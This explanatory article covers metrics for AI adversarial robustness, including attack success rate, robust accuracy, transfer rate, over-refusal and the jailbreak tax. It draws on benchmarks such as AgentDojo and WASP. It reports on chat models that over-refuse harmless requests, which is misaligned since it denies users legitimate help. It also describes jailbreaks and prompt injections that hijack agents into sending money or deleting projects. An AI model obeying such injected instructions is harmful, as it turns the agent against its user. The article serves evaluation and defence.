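# Measuring how well AI systems resist attack: accuracy under attack, attack success rate, robustness and transferability

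## What the four measures are and what each assumes

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning system keeps behaving correctly while someone tries to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. It now also covers chat models and AI agents, which are language models that can read files, send messages and operate other software on a person's behalf.

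Researchers and developers mostly express robustness through four measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly after a particular attack on them. Robust accuracy is the share it handles correctly no matter what an attacker does within a stated limit. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks, or of attackers' goals, that succeed. The transfer rate is the share of attacks built on one model that also work on another. All four are percentages and come from similar experiments, so they are easy to confuse, but they rest on quite different assumptions.

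### Three examples of an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. The standard image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs by the object in them. They changed the pixels by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They chose whether to raise or lower each pixel using the gradient, which shows the direction of change that increases the network's error. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered panda a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)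 also introduces it with a panda.

Chat models brought a different sort of attack, the jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused help with setting up a phishing website might reword the request until the model complies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation of a base prompt, which states the harmful request plainly, into another prompt, for instance by adding text at the end. Some jailbreaks leave the prompt alone and change the settings under which the model generates its answer. Unlike the change to the panda image, these changes don't have to be small or invisible.

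With agents, the attacker can be someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through recent bank transactions, and the description of one payment contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task, and it succeeds if the agent obeys. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents against such attacks in simulated banking, office work, travel booking and workplace chat. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the injected instructions in AgentDojo misuse the same harmless tools the agent needs for the user's task. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by removing a dangerous tool.

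### The threat model

An attack's success rate is meaningful only under a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could paint over the whole picture or tamper with the model's stored weights.

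An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Someone trying to get malware past a detector, for example, needs a harmful program to be labeled "harmless" and gains nothing if a harmless program is labeled harmful.

Capabilities cover what the attacker may alter and by how much. For images, the usual rule is a perturbation budget, which specifies how to measure the distance between the original and altered pictures and the largest distance allowed. Small changes are not always the right restriction. Carlini and colleagues note that altered malware has to keep doing its damage, and its size hardly matters. For a chat model, the attacker may typically write anything, and the number of tries is more likely to be the limit that matters. For an agent, the limit is which documents or messages the attacker can write to.

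An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can see only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender a secret only if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace and cannot be worked out by querying the system. A system that holds up in a properly conducted white-box test should also hold up against an attacker who sees less, but one that holds up in a black-box test may not hold up against an attacker who sees more.

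Papers use these labels differently, so they need checking in each one. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call an attacker who can query the model "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for one who has no access to it and must build the attack on some other model. Two black-box success rates may therefore refer to attackers with very different access to the model.

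*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts goals by whether the attack targets availability, integrity or privacy. The measures below cover wrong or forbidden outputs, but not attacks that overload the system or extract private data from it.

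### Formulas for the measures

Let $f$ be the system under test and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ a set of test inputs with their correct answers. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy, the baseline for everything else, is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

An attack $A$ is a procedure that takes an input and returns an altered version $A(x_i)$ within the limits of the threat model. Accuracy under that attack is

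$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))=y_i].$$

For robust accuracy, let $d$ be the distance and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. Then

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

The minimum is 1 if the system is right on every permitted version of the input and 0 if any version fools it. The formula doesn't depend on a particular attack. The idea comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which defined a classifier's risk as its average loss when an adversary picks the worst permitted change to each input. Robust accuracy replaces the loss with whether the classifier is right or wrong. An actual attack finds just one permitted version of each input, not necessarily the worst, so $\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)\le\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$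 on the same test set, and measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Many papers still report accuracy under attack as robust accuracy.

ASR turns the viewpoint round and counts the attacker's successes. It needs a list of goals $G=\{g_1,\dots,g_m\}$ and a judge $J$, which may be a person, a rule or another model, and which returns 1 if the system's response achieves the goal:

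$$\mathrm{ASR}(f,A,G,J)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}J\big(f(A(g_j)),\,g_j\big).$$

For a classifier the judge only has to compare labels. Let $I$ be the set of inputs that the system gets right before the attack, and $t_i\neq y_i$ the wrong label that the attacker wants for input $i$. The two forms are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))\neq y_i],\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i,t_i))=t_i].$$

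*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses these definitions and excludes images the model already misclassifies, since those errors require no attack. Making a model output a chosen label is harder than causing any error. In the paper's tests on 18 image classifiers, the one-step attack from the panda example produced a randomly chosen target label in under 3% of cases at every setting, so an ASR is nearly useless unless it is marked "targeted" or "untargeted".

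For agents, the measures differ even more. *AgentDojo* pairs each user task with an injected task and defines three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it solves the user's task with no harmful side effects, and one minus that share is the untargeted ASR. The targeted ASR is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. *CT0* (2026), a paper on models for cybersecurity, still uses benign utility and targeted attack success in essentially this sense.

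A classifier that gives the attacker's label has necessarily failed to give the right one, but an agent's scores on the user's task and the attacker's do not mirror each other in this way. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. The model completed the user's task in 24.85% of cases and the attacker's in 4.24%, so in at least 70.9% of cases it completed neither. Its low ASR is partly due to how rarely it completed any task.

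The transfer rate needs a second model. Let $h$ be a surrogate, on which the attacker builds the attack $A_h$, and let $H$ be the set of goals on which $A_h$ succeeds against $h$ itself. Then

$$\mathrm{T}(h\to f)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}J\big(f(A_h(g_j)),\,g_j\big).$$

Definitions in the literature are looser than this. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) gives a formula that counts the inputs on which the target's answer changes, but its experiments report the proportion of adversarial examples made for one model that another model misclassifies. The two measures can differ because an answer can change from wrong to right, or stay wrong.

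A transfer rate applies to a specific source model and target model, in that order, and it assumes that the target could classify the original inputs correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fed examples built on each of six digit classifiers to the other five. Examples built on a small neural network produced a 21.1% error rate on a heavily constrained linear classifier, but that classifier already got 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong, so the attack did not raise its error rate. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 48.1% on a network that made no errors on the unaltered training images.

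Language-model developers later adopted the vocabulary through red teaming, in which people or other models act as attackers to find faults. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the practice as traditionally qualitative, with testers using it to learn where a system was vulnerable and which kinds of attack worked. Testers increasingly also use it to produce numbers, often an ASR.

### What robustness describes and what ASR describes

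Robust accuracy is a system's accuracy when each input is changed in the worst way permitted. Ordinary testing is bad at finding these worst cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Random changes can also do far less damage than targeted changes that look harmless. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51%. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, aimed at the particular model, reduced accuracy to 0%.

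Attack success rate (ASR) describes a system, an attack, a set of goals and a judge together, so changing any one of them can change the rate.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate (ASR) both depend on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and measured 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box attacks built on other models. The network and the budget were the same in both tests, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than 46%. ASR varies in the same way for agents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, behind a defence called PIGuard, had an ASR of 0.0% against a fixed set of injections and 8.2% against injections that the AutoDojo benchmark generated, so a test with only the fixed set would have made the defence look perfect.

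An attack can have a low ASR against a network that is easy to fool. Su and colleagues ran one well-known attack with a setting that required a wide margin of confidence in the wrong answer. Its success rate against a small network called MobileNet-0.50-160 was close to zero. Yet when they compared how large a change it took to fool each of the 18 networks, this one was among the most vulnerable. The near-zero rate came almost entirely from the attack's setting, because networks produce raw scores on different scales and the same margin can be easy to reach on one and nearly impossible on another.

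ASR also depends on the tasks. *AutoDojo* groups its banking tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. With no defence, attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the group with the most delegation, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% in the group where the user had specified everything. The groups are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but changing the mix of tasks could raise or lower a benchmark's headline ASR.

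ASR also depends on the system's settings and the rules for judging success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request was vague, so they added an instruction saying that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. They also report a strict count, which requires the attacker's action to go through with the right details, and a relaxed count, which includes botched attempts. Both counts are valid, but an ASR under one should not be compared with an ASR under the other.

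Chat models are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR) rather than robust accuracy, probably because the set of permitted inputs has no natural limit. If a user may type anything, the worst case covers every possible text, and a model scores zero if every harmful request has at least one jailbreak that works. Nearly every model would score zero, so robust accuracy would be no use for comparing them. ASR does differ between models, but it depends on much more than the system being tested.

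### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use drug trials to explain what an attack success rate (ASR) measures. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors care about these figures because they estimate the chances of survival for patients in general. No one would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it enrolled.

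An ASR likewise estimates a probability. Three things define it: a success criterion $J^*$, which settles what truly counts as undesirable behaviour; a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals that the evaluator cares about; and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources and how many tries count towards one goal. For a single try, in the notation above,

$$\alpha=\mathbb{P}_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J^*\big(f(A(g)),\,g\big)=1\big],$$

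with the conditions fixing $A$ and the settings of $f$. The evaluator never sees $\alpha$. The list $G$ stands in for the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the practical judge $J$ stands in for the criterion $J^*$, and the ASR is the resulting estimate.

They count goals here, so they consider the name "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading. The entry for ASR in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, instead divides successful attacks by attempts, so the same name is used for both measures.

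Two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer if they meet two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. An ASR that allows hundreds of tries at each goal is not comparable to one that allows a single try. Comparisons between categories of harm often fail this condition too. A model may appear more vulnerable on adult content than on hate speech only because the benchmark's hate-speech prompts are harder. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts reflected what people ask a deployed system.

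The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately estimate the probability it is meant to measure. A poor list of goals can undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts that one large jailbreak study had listed under forbidden political activities against the OpenAI policy that the study relied on. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR on that list is therefore weak evidence that a model breaks the policy. A judge that makes different errors on different systems can also undermine validity, even when everyone uses the same judge.

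Larger samples and tighter confidence intervals do not help with either condition, because they address chance variation and these faults are systematic. A precise definition does not help either. To use the paper's example, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would not show whether the responses were undesirable.

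This standard may be excessive for a developer who only wants to know whether today's version does worse than yesterday's on the same prompts. A fixed attack, list of prompts and judge will often be enough for that, provided that someone has checked the judge on both versions and nobody claims the new version is safer in general. The larger difficulty is that the framework leaves the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ and $J^*$ to the evaluator, and reasonable people will choose differently. The framework can show that two published numbers measure different things, but not which of those things matters.

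The table sets the measures side by side, with clean accuracy as the baseline.

| Measure | What it counts | What it assumes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered inputs that the system handles correctly | Nobody is attacking, and the test inputs resemble those in real use | How well does the system work in ordinary conditions? |
| Accuracy under attack | Inputs that the system still handles correctly after one particular attack | The attack stays within the threat model; to read the result as robust accuracy, also that no permitted attack does better | How well does the system hold up against this attack? |
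| Robust accuracy | Inputs that the system handles correctly under every permitted change | The distance and budget capture what a real attacker could do | How much accuracy is left in the worst case? |
| Untargeted ASR | Inputs or tasks on which the attack causes any failure | The system would have succeeded without the attack | How often can this attacker make the system fail? |
| Targeted ASR | Goals for which the attacker gets the specific result wanted | The goals represent those of real attackers, and the judge recognises success | How often does this attacker get what they want? |
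| Transfer rate | Attacks that succeed on a surrogate and then also on the target | The target handles the original inputs correctly, and the surrogate is one that an attacker could obtain | How exposed is the target to someone who builds the attack on another model? |

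## Choosing the denominator, and allowing for systems that are weak or refuse everything

Researchers use two denominators for the ASR of a classifier. Su and colleagues divide by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a conditional ASR. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide by the number of all inputs in the test set, which gives an unconditional ASR.

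If a model misclassifies 30% of clean images, an "attack" that changes nothing has an unconditional ASR of 30%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by testing only on inputs that every system in the comparison handled correctly beforehand. Their formula divides by the total number of test inputs, which include no earlier mistakes. Anyone checking a published ASR therefore needs to know how the researchers chose the inputs, because the formula alone can mislead.

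### How accuracy and ASR are connected

Conditional ASR, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are tied together, so any two of them give the third. Let $I$ again be the set of inputs that the system gets right before the attack, out of $n$ in total. Accuracy under attack splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))=y_i]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\notin I}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))=y_i].$$

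The sum over $i\notin I$ covers inputs that the system already got wrong. An attack could in principle correct one of these by accident, but evaluators normally leave them alone and score them as wrong, which makes this sum zero. (For robust accuracy it is zero by definition, because the unaltered input is one of the permitted versions.) In the sum over $i\in I$, an untargeted attack succeeds on a share of the inputs equal to the conditional ASR and leaves the rest correct. Since $|I|/n$ is the clean accuracy,

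$$\mathrm{Acc}_A=\frac{|I|}{n}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{Acc}\times(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

The unconditional rate is everything that isn't correct after the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}}=1-\mathrm{Acc}_A=(1-\mathrm{Acc})+\mathrm{Acc}\times\mathrm{ASR}.$$

Here $1-\mathrm{Acc}$ is the error rate without any attacker, and $\mathrm{Acc}\times\mathrm{ASR}$ is the part that the attacker added.

These equations only work for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack that produces a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted lowers accuracy without counting as a success, so using a targeted ASR in the equations overstates accuracy under attack.

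### A case where the two measures disagree

Suppose that two image classifiers face the same attack on the same 1,000 pictures. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 (95%) | 700 (70%) |
| Still correct after the attack | 570 (57%) | 490 (49%) |
| Lost to the attack | 380 | 210 |
| Conditional ASR | 380/950 = 40% | 210/700 = 30% |
| Unconditional ASR | 430/1,000 = 43% | 510/1,000 = 51% |

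Model A is better by accuracy under attack, and Model B is better by conditional ASR. Both calculations are correct. B loses a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, but it gave far fewer correct answers before the attack.

Accuracy under attack is more relevant to someone choosing a model, because it is the share of right answers users would get if an attacker altered every picture. If the attacker alters only a share $p$ of the pictures, A's accuracy is $95-38p$ per cent and B's is $70-21p$ per cent. A is more accurate for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so on these numbers B's lower ASR is not a reason to deploy it.

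Conditional ASR measures only how likely an attack is to overturn a correct answer. This helps researchers test whether a training method makes a model's decisions more stable, separately from whether it makes them more accurate. It is also the natural figure for comparing two attacks on one model. Clean accuracy is then fixed, so both denominators rank the attacks in the same order. The rankings can differ only when comparing different systems.

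Even for the narrower question, comparing conditional ASRs can be unfair, because each model has its own denominator. The 700 pictures that B gets right are probably the easy ones, while A's 950 include harder pictures that A classifies correctly by a thin margin. In the invented example, suppose that A also gets all of B's 700 right, and that 180 of A's 380 losses are among those pictures and 200 are among its other 250. On the shared 700, A's ASR is 180/700, or about 26%, against B's 30%, so A also does better on ASR.

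This is the reason for testing on inputs that every system got right. Su and colleagues did this with their 18 classifiers and got results consistent with their main ones, so the choice of denominator evidently did not drive their conclusions. But only 327 of their 1,000 images were left. The weakest model largely determines which images remain, and one of the 18 had a published accuracy of 41.5%. Adding another weak model would shrink the set again and change every other model's score. A shared subset is therefore a good check on a ranking but a poor source for a headline number, since it only shows how the systems do on easy inputs.

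The extreme case is a classifier that labels every picture "cat". On a test set with ten equally common categories, its clean accuracy is 10%. No attack can change its answer, so its accuracy under attack is also 10% and its conditional ASR is zero, whether targeted or untargeted. It would rank first on a leaderboard sorted by conditional ASR. Its unconditional ASR of 90% reveals the high error rate, but not that the attacks caused none of the errors.

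### Chat models that refuse too much

A chat model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero for the same reason as the "cat" classifier. Developers rarely go that far, but any filter or round of safety training that makes a model more cautious will tend to lower its ASR, even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Checking for this requires the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

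The standard tests use harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest has 250 handwritten ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest showed that overreaction to particular words was a main cause of false refusals. OR-Bench covered 32 models and found that the more safety-aligned ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. If that pattern holds for two models being compared, the one with the lower ASR may also refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users.

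These tests have become too easy for the newest models. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on prompts from ten public collections and described the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated" (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). A near-zero refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence about whether a 2026 model is too cautious. The developer might also have trained the model on prompts like these.

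Refusals are still common in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational protein design, giving each model each request five times. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. The benign version involves a human protein with no biosecurity warning, the borderline version involves a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version involves a protein from a toxin or an agent under special legal control. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

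That range covers all three versions together, so it is not an over-refusal rate. A model could score 30% by refusing most of the dual-use requests and few others, or by refusing at random. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J=\text{share refused where refusal is right}-\text{share refused where refusal is wrong}.$$

A model that refuses everything has $J = 1-1 = 0$, and so does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the dual-use requests.

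$J$ is clearly better than the plain refusal rate, but someone has to decide which refusals are right. That decision is debatable here, because the description of the requests as legitimate research comes from Weidener and colleagues, who work at a company. A separate set of 15 requests that a model ought to refuse is less open to dispute, and three of the models failed to refuse even those. $J$ also counts each reply as either a refusal or an answer, but at the dual-use level, nine of 18 models often hedged while still giving some help.

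The developer's instructions, which come before the conversation, also affect the results. When Weidener and colleagues tried other instructions on five of the models and 36 of the requests, the results moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other companies' models. Extra context doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to comply. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that invoking legal authority made small models that run on an organisation's own computers refuse more. An evaluator should therefore measure ASR and over-refusal on the same system with the same instructions and filters, because otherwise the two numbers may describe different products.

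How much over-refusal is worth accepting depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a new filter cuts a model's ASR from 20% to 10% but raises its over-refusal rate from 1% to 3%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, then a million requests include 1,000 attacks, and the filter stops 100 that would have succeeded. It also refuses about 20,000 more harmless requests, or 200 for every attack stopped. That might be well worth accepting if the attacks concern biological weapons, but far too many refusals if they concern rude jokes. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers make that judgement for their own traffic.

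### When a successful jailbreak gives a bad answer

A model that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful. Jailbreaks often work by hiding the request in a story, translating it or rewriting it many times, and any of these might make the model's answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the quality of the answers suffers.

Checking whether weapon instructions are any good takes an expert, and the evaluator also needs to know how well the same model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. In some tests they instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology. In others they reworded school mathematics problems so that they mentioned bombs or drug trafficking, which led Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse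 most of them without further training. They then ran eight jailbreaks and marked the answers.

By their formula, a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives anything other than a refusal. Let BaseUtil be the accuracy of the original model, before anyone made it refuse, and JailUtil the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it did not refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

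$$\mathrm{JTax}=\frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil}-\mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}.$$

The tax varied widely between attacks. Under PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B lost over 90% of its accuracy on school mathematics (the paper gives both 91% and 92%). The original model got 93.9% of these problems right, so about 8% of the jailbroken answers would have been correct. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced its accuracy very little.

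The loss of accuracy came from the jailbreaks, not from the steps that made the model refuse. When Nikolić and colleagues overrode the instruction to refuse, the model's accuracy fully recovered. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder mathematics did not consistently increase the loss.

How often a jailbreak succeeded was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. On the biology questions, many-shot jailbreaking got past the refusals less than 20% of the time but largely preserved answer quality. On the reworded mathematics problems, PAIR and a similar method got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy across the jailbreaks was 26%.

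The share of all questions on which the attacker gets a correct answer is

$$\mathrm{JailSucc}\times\mathrm{BaseUtil}\times(1-\mathrm{JTax}),$$

where JailSucc is the success rate. With invented numbers, take a model that normally gets 90% of questions right. A jailbreak with a 95% success rate and an 80% tax yields correct answers to about 17% of questions. One with a 40% success rate and a 5% tax yields 34%. An ASR that counts any non-refusal would rank these two the wrong way round for an attacker who needs correct information.

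This matters less for some harms. An abusive message does damage whether or not it is accurate, and a fraudster may not mind clumsy wording. Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since one wrong step ruins a calculation, while instructions with one error may still help someone. And an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces accuracy least, so a high average tax across eight methods should not reassure a defender much. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust an ASR based only on checking for refusals. Some judges also grade the quality of the answer, which helps if they can recognise a wrong one.

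### How AgentDojo separates usefulness from security

A weak agent can look secure, just as a chat model that refuses everything can. An agent that cannot use a banking application will not send money to an attacker, which is why *AgentDojo* reports utility as well as ASR.

The original version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's tasks across four simulated settings. It pairs every user task with every attacker's task in the same setting, giving $40\times6$ cases for office work, $21\times5$ for workplace chat, $20\times7$ for travel and $16\times9$ for banking, or 629 in all. Later work uses a larger version with over 900 pairs, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Code checks the final state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the agent did each task. The designers chose this over using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent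 might also fool the judge.

The table gives results for six of the ten models in the 2024 paper, all now old, under one generic attack. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of benign utility lost under attack.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 35% |
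| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% | −2% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.95% | 1% |

Command R+ is easily the most secure model by targeted ASR alone, but it completes only a quarter of its users' tasks when nobody is attacking. The paper found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works.

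Comparing models of similar ability gives more trustworthy evidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same benign utility, yet the attacker's success rate is about four times as high against GPT-4o. Claude's lower rate is therefore hard to attribute to general incompetence. But this was a single attack, and another might have worked better against Claude.

Like the unconditional rate for classifiers, AgentDojo's untargeted ASR counts failures that the attack did not cause. It is defined as one minus utility under attack. Command R+ therefore has an untargeted ASR of about 75%, although the attack lowered its utility by only 0.3 percentage points and the agent would have failed nearly all of those tasks anyway.

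The equation linking accuracy and ASR does not always hold for agents either. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it would give a conditional ASR of −2%, which is impossible. Agents behave a little differently on each run, so some tasks that failed without an attack succeeded under attack, which the equation assumes never happens. The difference is well within the margin of error. A careful evaluator would run each task several times without an attack before deciding which ones the agent can do.

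Benign utility should be a share of the 97 user tasks, but the published scores appear to be shares of 629. GPT-4o's 69.00% is 434 out of 629 and does not match any whole number out of 97. Each banking task therefore counts nine times and each office task six. This makes the scores with and without an attack easier to compare, but another team that averaged over the 97 tasks could get a different score from the same behaviour.

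A defence can also produce a low ASR by making the agent fail at its tasks. One defence tested on GPT-4o, a detector that stops the agent when it flags a suspected injection, cut utility under attack from 50% to 21%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since stopping the agent after a correct detection also ends the user's task. But the detector raised so many false alarms that it badly damaged the agent's ordinary work, much as an over-cautious chat model refuses harmless requests.

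### Hijacking an agent and completing the attack

An injection has to do two things. It has to hijack the agent, which means diverting it from the user's task, and the agent then has to complete what the attacker wants. If an agent never completes the attacker's task without having been diverted, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=P(\text{hijacked})\times P(\text{completes the attacker's task}\mid\text{hijacked}).$$

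In a hypothetical comparison, attackers hijack agent A 80% of the time, but it then completes only 20% of their tasks, so its ASR is $0.8\times0.2=16\%$. They hijack agent B only 30% of the time, but it then completes 90% of their tasks, so its ASR is $0.3\times0.9=27\%$. Agent A causes less harm today, but it is much easier to turn against its user. If its developer swapped in a model that completes 90% of tasks and obeys attackers just as often, its ASR would rise to 72%.

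*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the two parts separately. It is a benchmark for agents that use websites, and runs working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and of a discussion forum based on Reddit. The attacker can post comments, forum threads or reports of software problems, as any member of the public could, but cannot alter the site. The attacker has 21 possible goals, including deleting a project and changing the email address on an account. Each goal is combined with two user tasks on the site and two ways of writing the injection, which makes 84 cases.

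A rule checks the final state of the website to see whether the attacker's goal was met. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the attacker hijacked the agent, so the hijack rate is the less certain of the two figures. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Hijacked, out of 84 | Attacker's goal completed | Completed, as a share of hijacked | User's task completed |
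|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard setup | 29 | 2 | 7% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling setup | 45 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, standard setup | 27 | 1 | 4% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 3 | 7% | 61% |
| o1, instructions as "system" | 72 | 14 | 19% | 70% |
| o1, instructions as "developer" | 49 | 13 | 27% | 67% |

Across the agents tested, the injections hijacked between 17% and 86% of runs, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They reviewed one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand and found that it took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half the cases. It then often clicked on irrelevant things, or sometimes returned to the user's task.

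The two GPT-4o-mini rows show how badly ASR alone can mislead. The tool-calling setup was meant to make the model give web content less authority than the user's instructions. With this setup, the attacker's success rate fell from 2.4% to zero, but the agent was hijacked more often and completed far fewer of its user's tasks. The zero is therefore not evidence that the defence worked. The setup changed several things at once, so the defence may not have caused the rise in hijacking.

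The two o1 rows point to a different mistake, which is assuming that fewer hijackings mean a similar drop in harm to users. Moving the agent's general instructions from one type of message to another cut hijackings from 72 to 49, but the number of goals the attacker completed fell only from 14 to 13. With so few completed attacks, a real gain or loss would be hard to detect.

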